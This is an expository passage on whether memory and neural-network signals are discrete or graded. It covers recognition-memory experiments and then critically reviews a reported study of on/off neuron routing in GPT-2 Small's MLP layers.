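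Later tests therefore relied less on the shape of the curve. Under a discrete-state model, studying a word more often makes people more likely to detect it but doesn't change how they rate it once they detect it, so the ratings should be a mixture of two fixed distributions whose proportions change. Under a graded model, the whole distribution should shift. Province and Rouder tested these predictions in 2012 and reported evidence for discrete states. A researcher could apply the same test to a language model's logits by checking whether the values for 100 prompts shift upwards together as the temperature rises, or whether prompts move one by one from a low cluster to a high one.

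Kellen and Klauer reached opposite conclusions with two different tests. In the first, described in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, people ranked words by how likely they were to have been studied, much like the second-choice test in vision, and the results supported graded strength. In 2015 they looked only at studied words that people had wrongly called "new". If strength is graded, a well-studied word that someone misses should usually fall just short of the cutoff, so people should be less sure that it is new. If memory is discrete, people are in the same state of guessing for every missed word, and their confidence shouldn't depend on how well they studied it. According to a summary from the University of Basel, the results favoured discrete states, and this test needs fewer extra assumptions than fitting whole curves.

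The answer may depend on the task. In *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, McAdoo, Key and Gronlund varied how similar in meaning the words were. They found evidence of graded strength when the new words resembled the studied ones, contrary to the 2015 result, and suggest that people may adapt the kind of evidence they use. For language models, this is a reason to repeat a test with both closely and widely spaced inputs before deciding that a quantity is discrete.

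### On/off routing inside GPT-2

Discrete steps may also occur within a network's own computation. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, searched for smooth structure in GPT-2 Small's MLP layers, which process each token separately, but found what looks like on/off switching.

Balogh subtracted the best linear approximation from each layer's output, then tried to predict the remaining nonlinear part with polynomials of degree 2 to 7, using 50 summary dimensions of the input. On tokens where the nonlinear part was large, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variation in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11, the last layer. It didn't help to sort the tokens into clusters first, in case each cluster followed its own smooth function.

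The failure of these fits is weak evidence for switching. A full cubic polynomial in 50 variables has 23,426 terms, but the analysis had about 7,000 suitable tokens for fitting. Leaving out the terms that multiply variables together would leave few enough to fit, but the fit would then miss any smooth function that depends on those products.

The activations are better evidence. Balogh counted a neuron as "on" if its output exceeded 0.1. In the last layer, seven neurons were on for most tokens. An eighth was on for 94.7% of the tokens where none of the seven were on, and for 0.5% of those where all seven were. None of 1,000 random sets of neurons with similar firing rates matched this contrast, and a network with random weights didn't show it.

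The pattern also predicted how much the layer mattered. Balogh removed the whole layer's output and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose by 43.3% at tokens where all seven neurons were off, and by 10.1% where all seven were on.

But the changes between these extremes were gradual. As the number of active neurons rose from zero to seven, the share of tokens that activated the eighth neuron fell through 84%, 56%, 24% and 10%, and the average size of the layer's output fell steadily from 194 to 70. Because these figures are averages over many tokens, they are about as consistent with a sharp switch on individual tokens as with a graded signal. Switching off the eighth neuron alone had no measurable effect, so the neuron reflects the layer's state but doesn't control it.

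Balogh's main evidence that the decision is binary is that the on/off values of eight neurons predicted which tokens need strong nonlinear processing about as well as their exact values did (79.2% and 78.8% accuracy). But 75% of the tokens belonged to one class by definition, so always guessing that class would score 75%, and neither set of values contained much information that could be lost. When the task was to predict how large the layer's output would be, the exact values explained 36% of the variation and the on/off values 22%.

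Balogh describes the layer's routing as binary but the signals it routes as continuous. Several middle layers showed no such routing. In two larger GPT-2 models, Balogh checked only the neurons with the same index numbers and found no clear pattern. Those neurons are unrelated to the original ones, so the result doesn't show whether larger models have their own version of the routing.

Even if the routing is binary, it concerns how much processing a token receives, and a temperature could pass through it and keep its exact value. To test for a hot/cold category, researchers would need to record these neurons along a temperature continuum and check whether they all change at the same point, since on/off neurons with different cutoffs can jointly encode a graded value.
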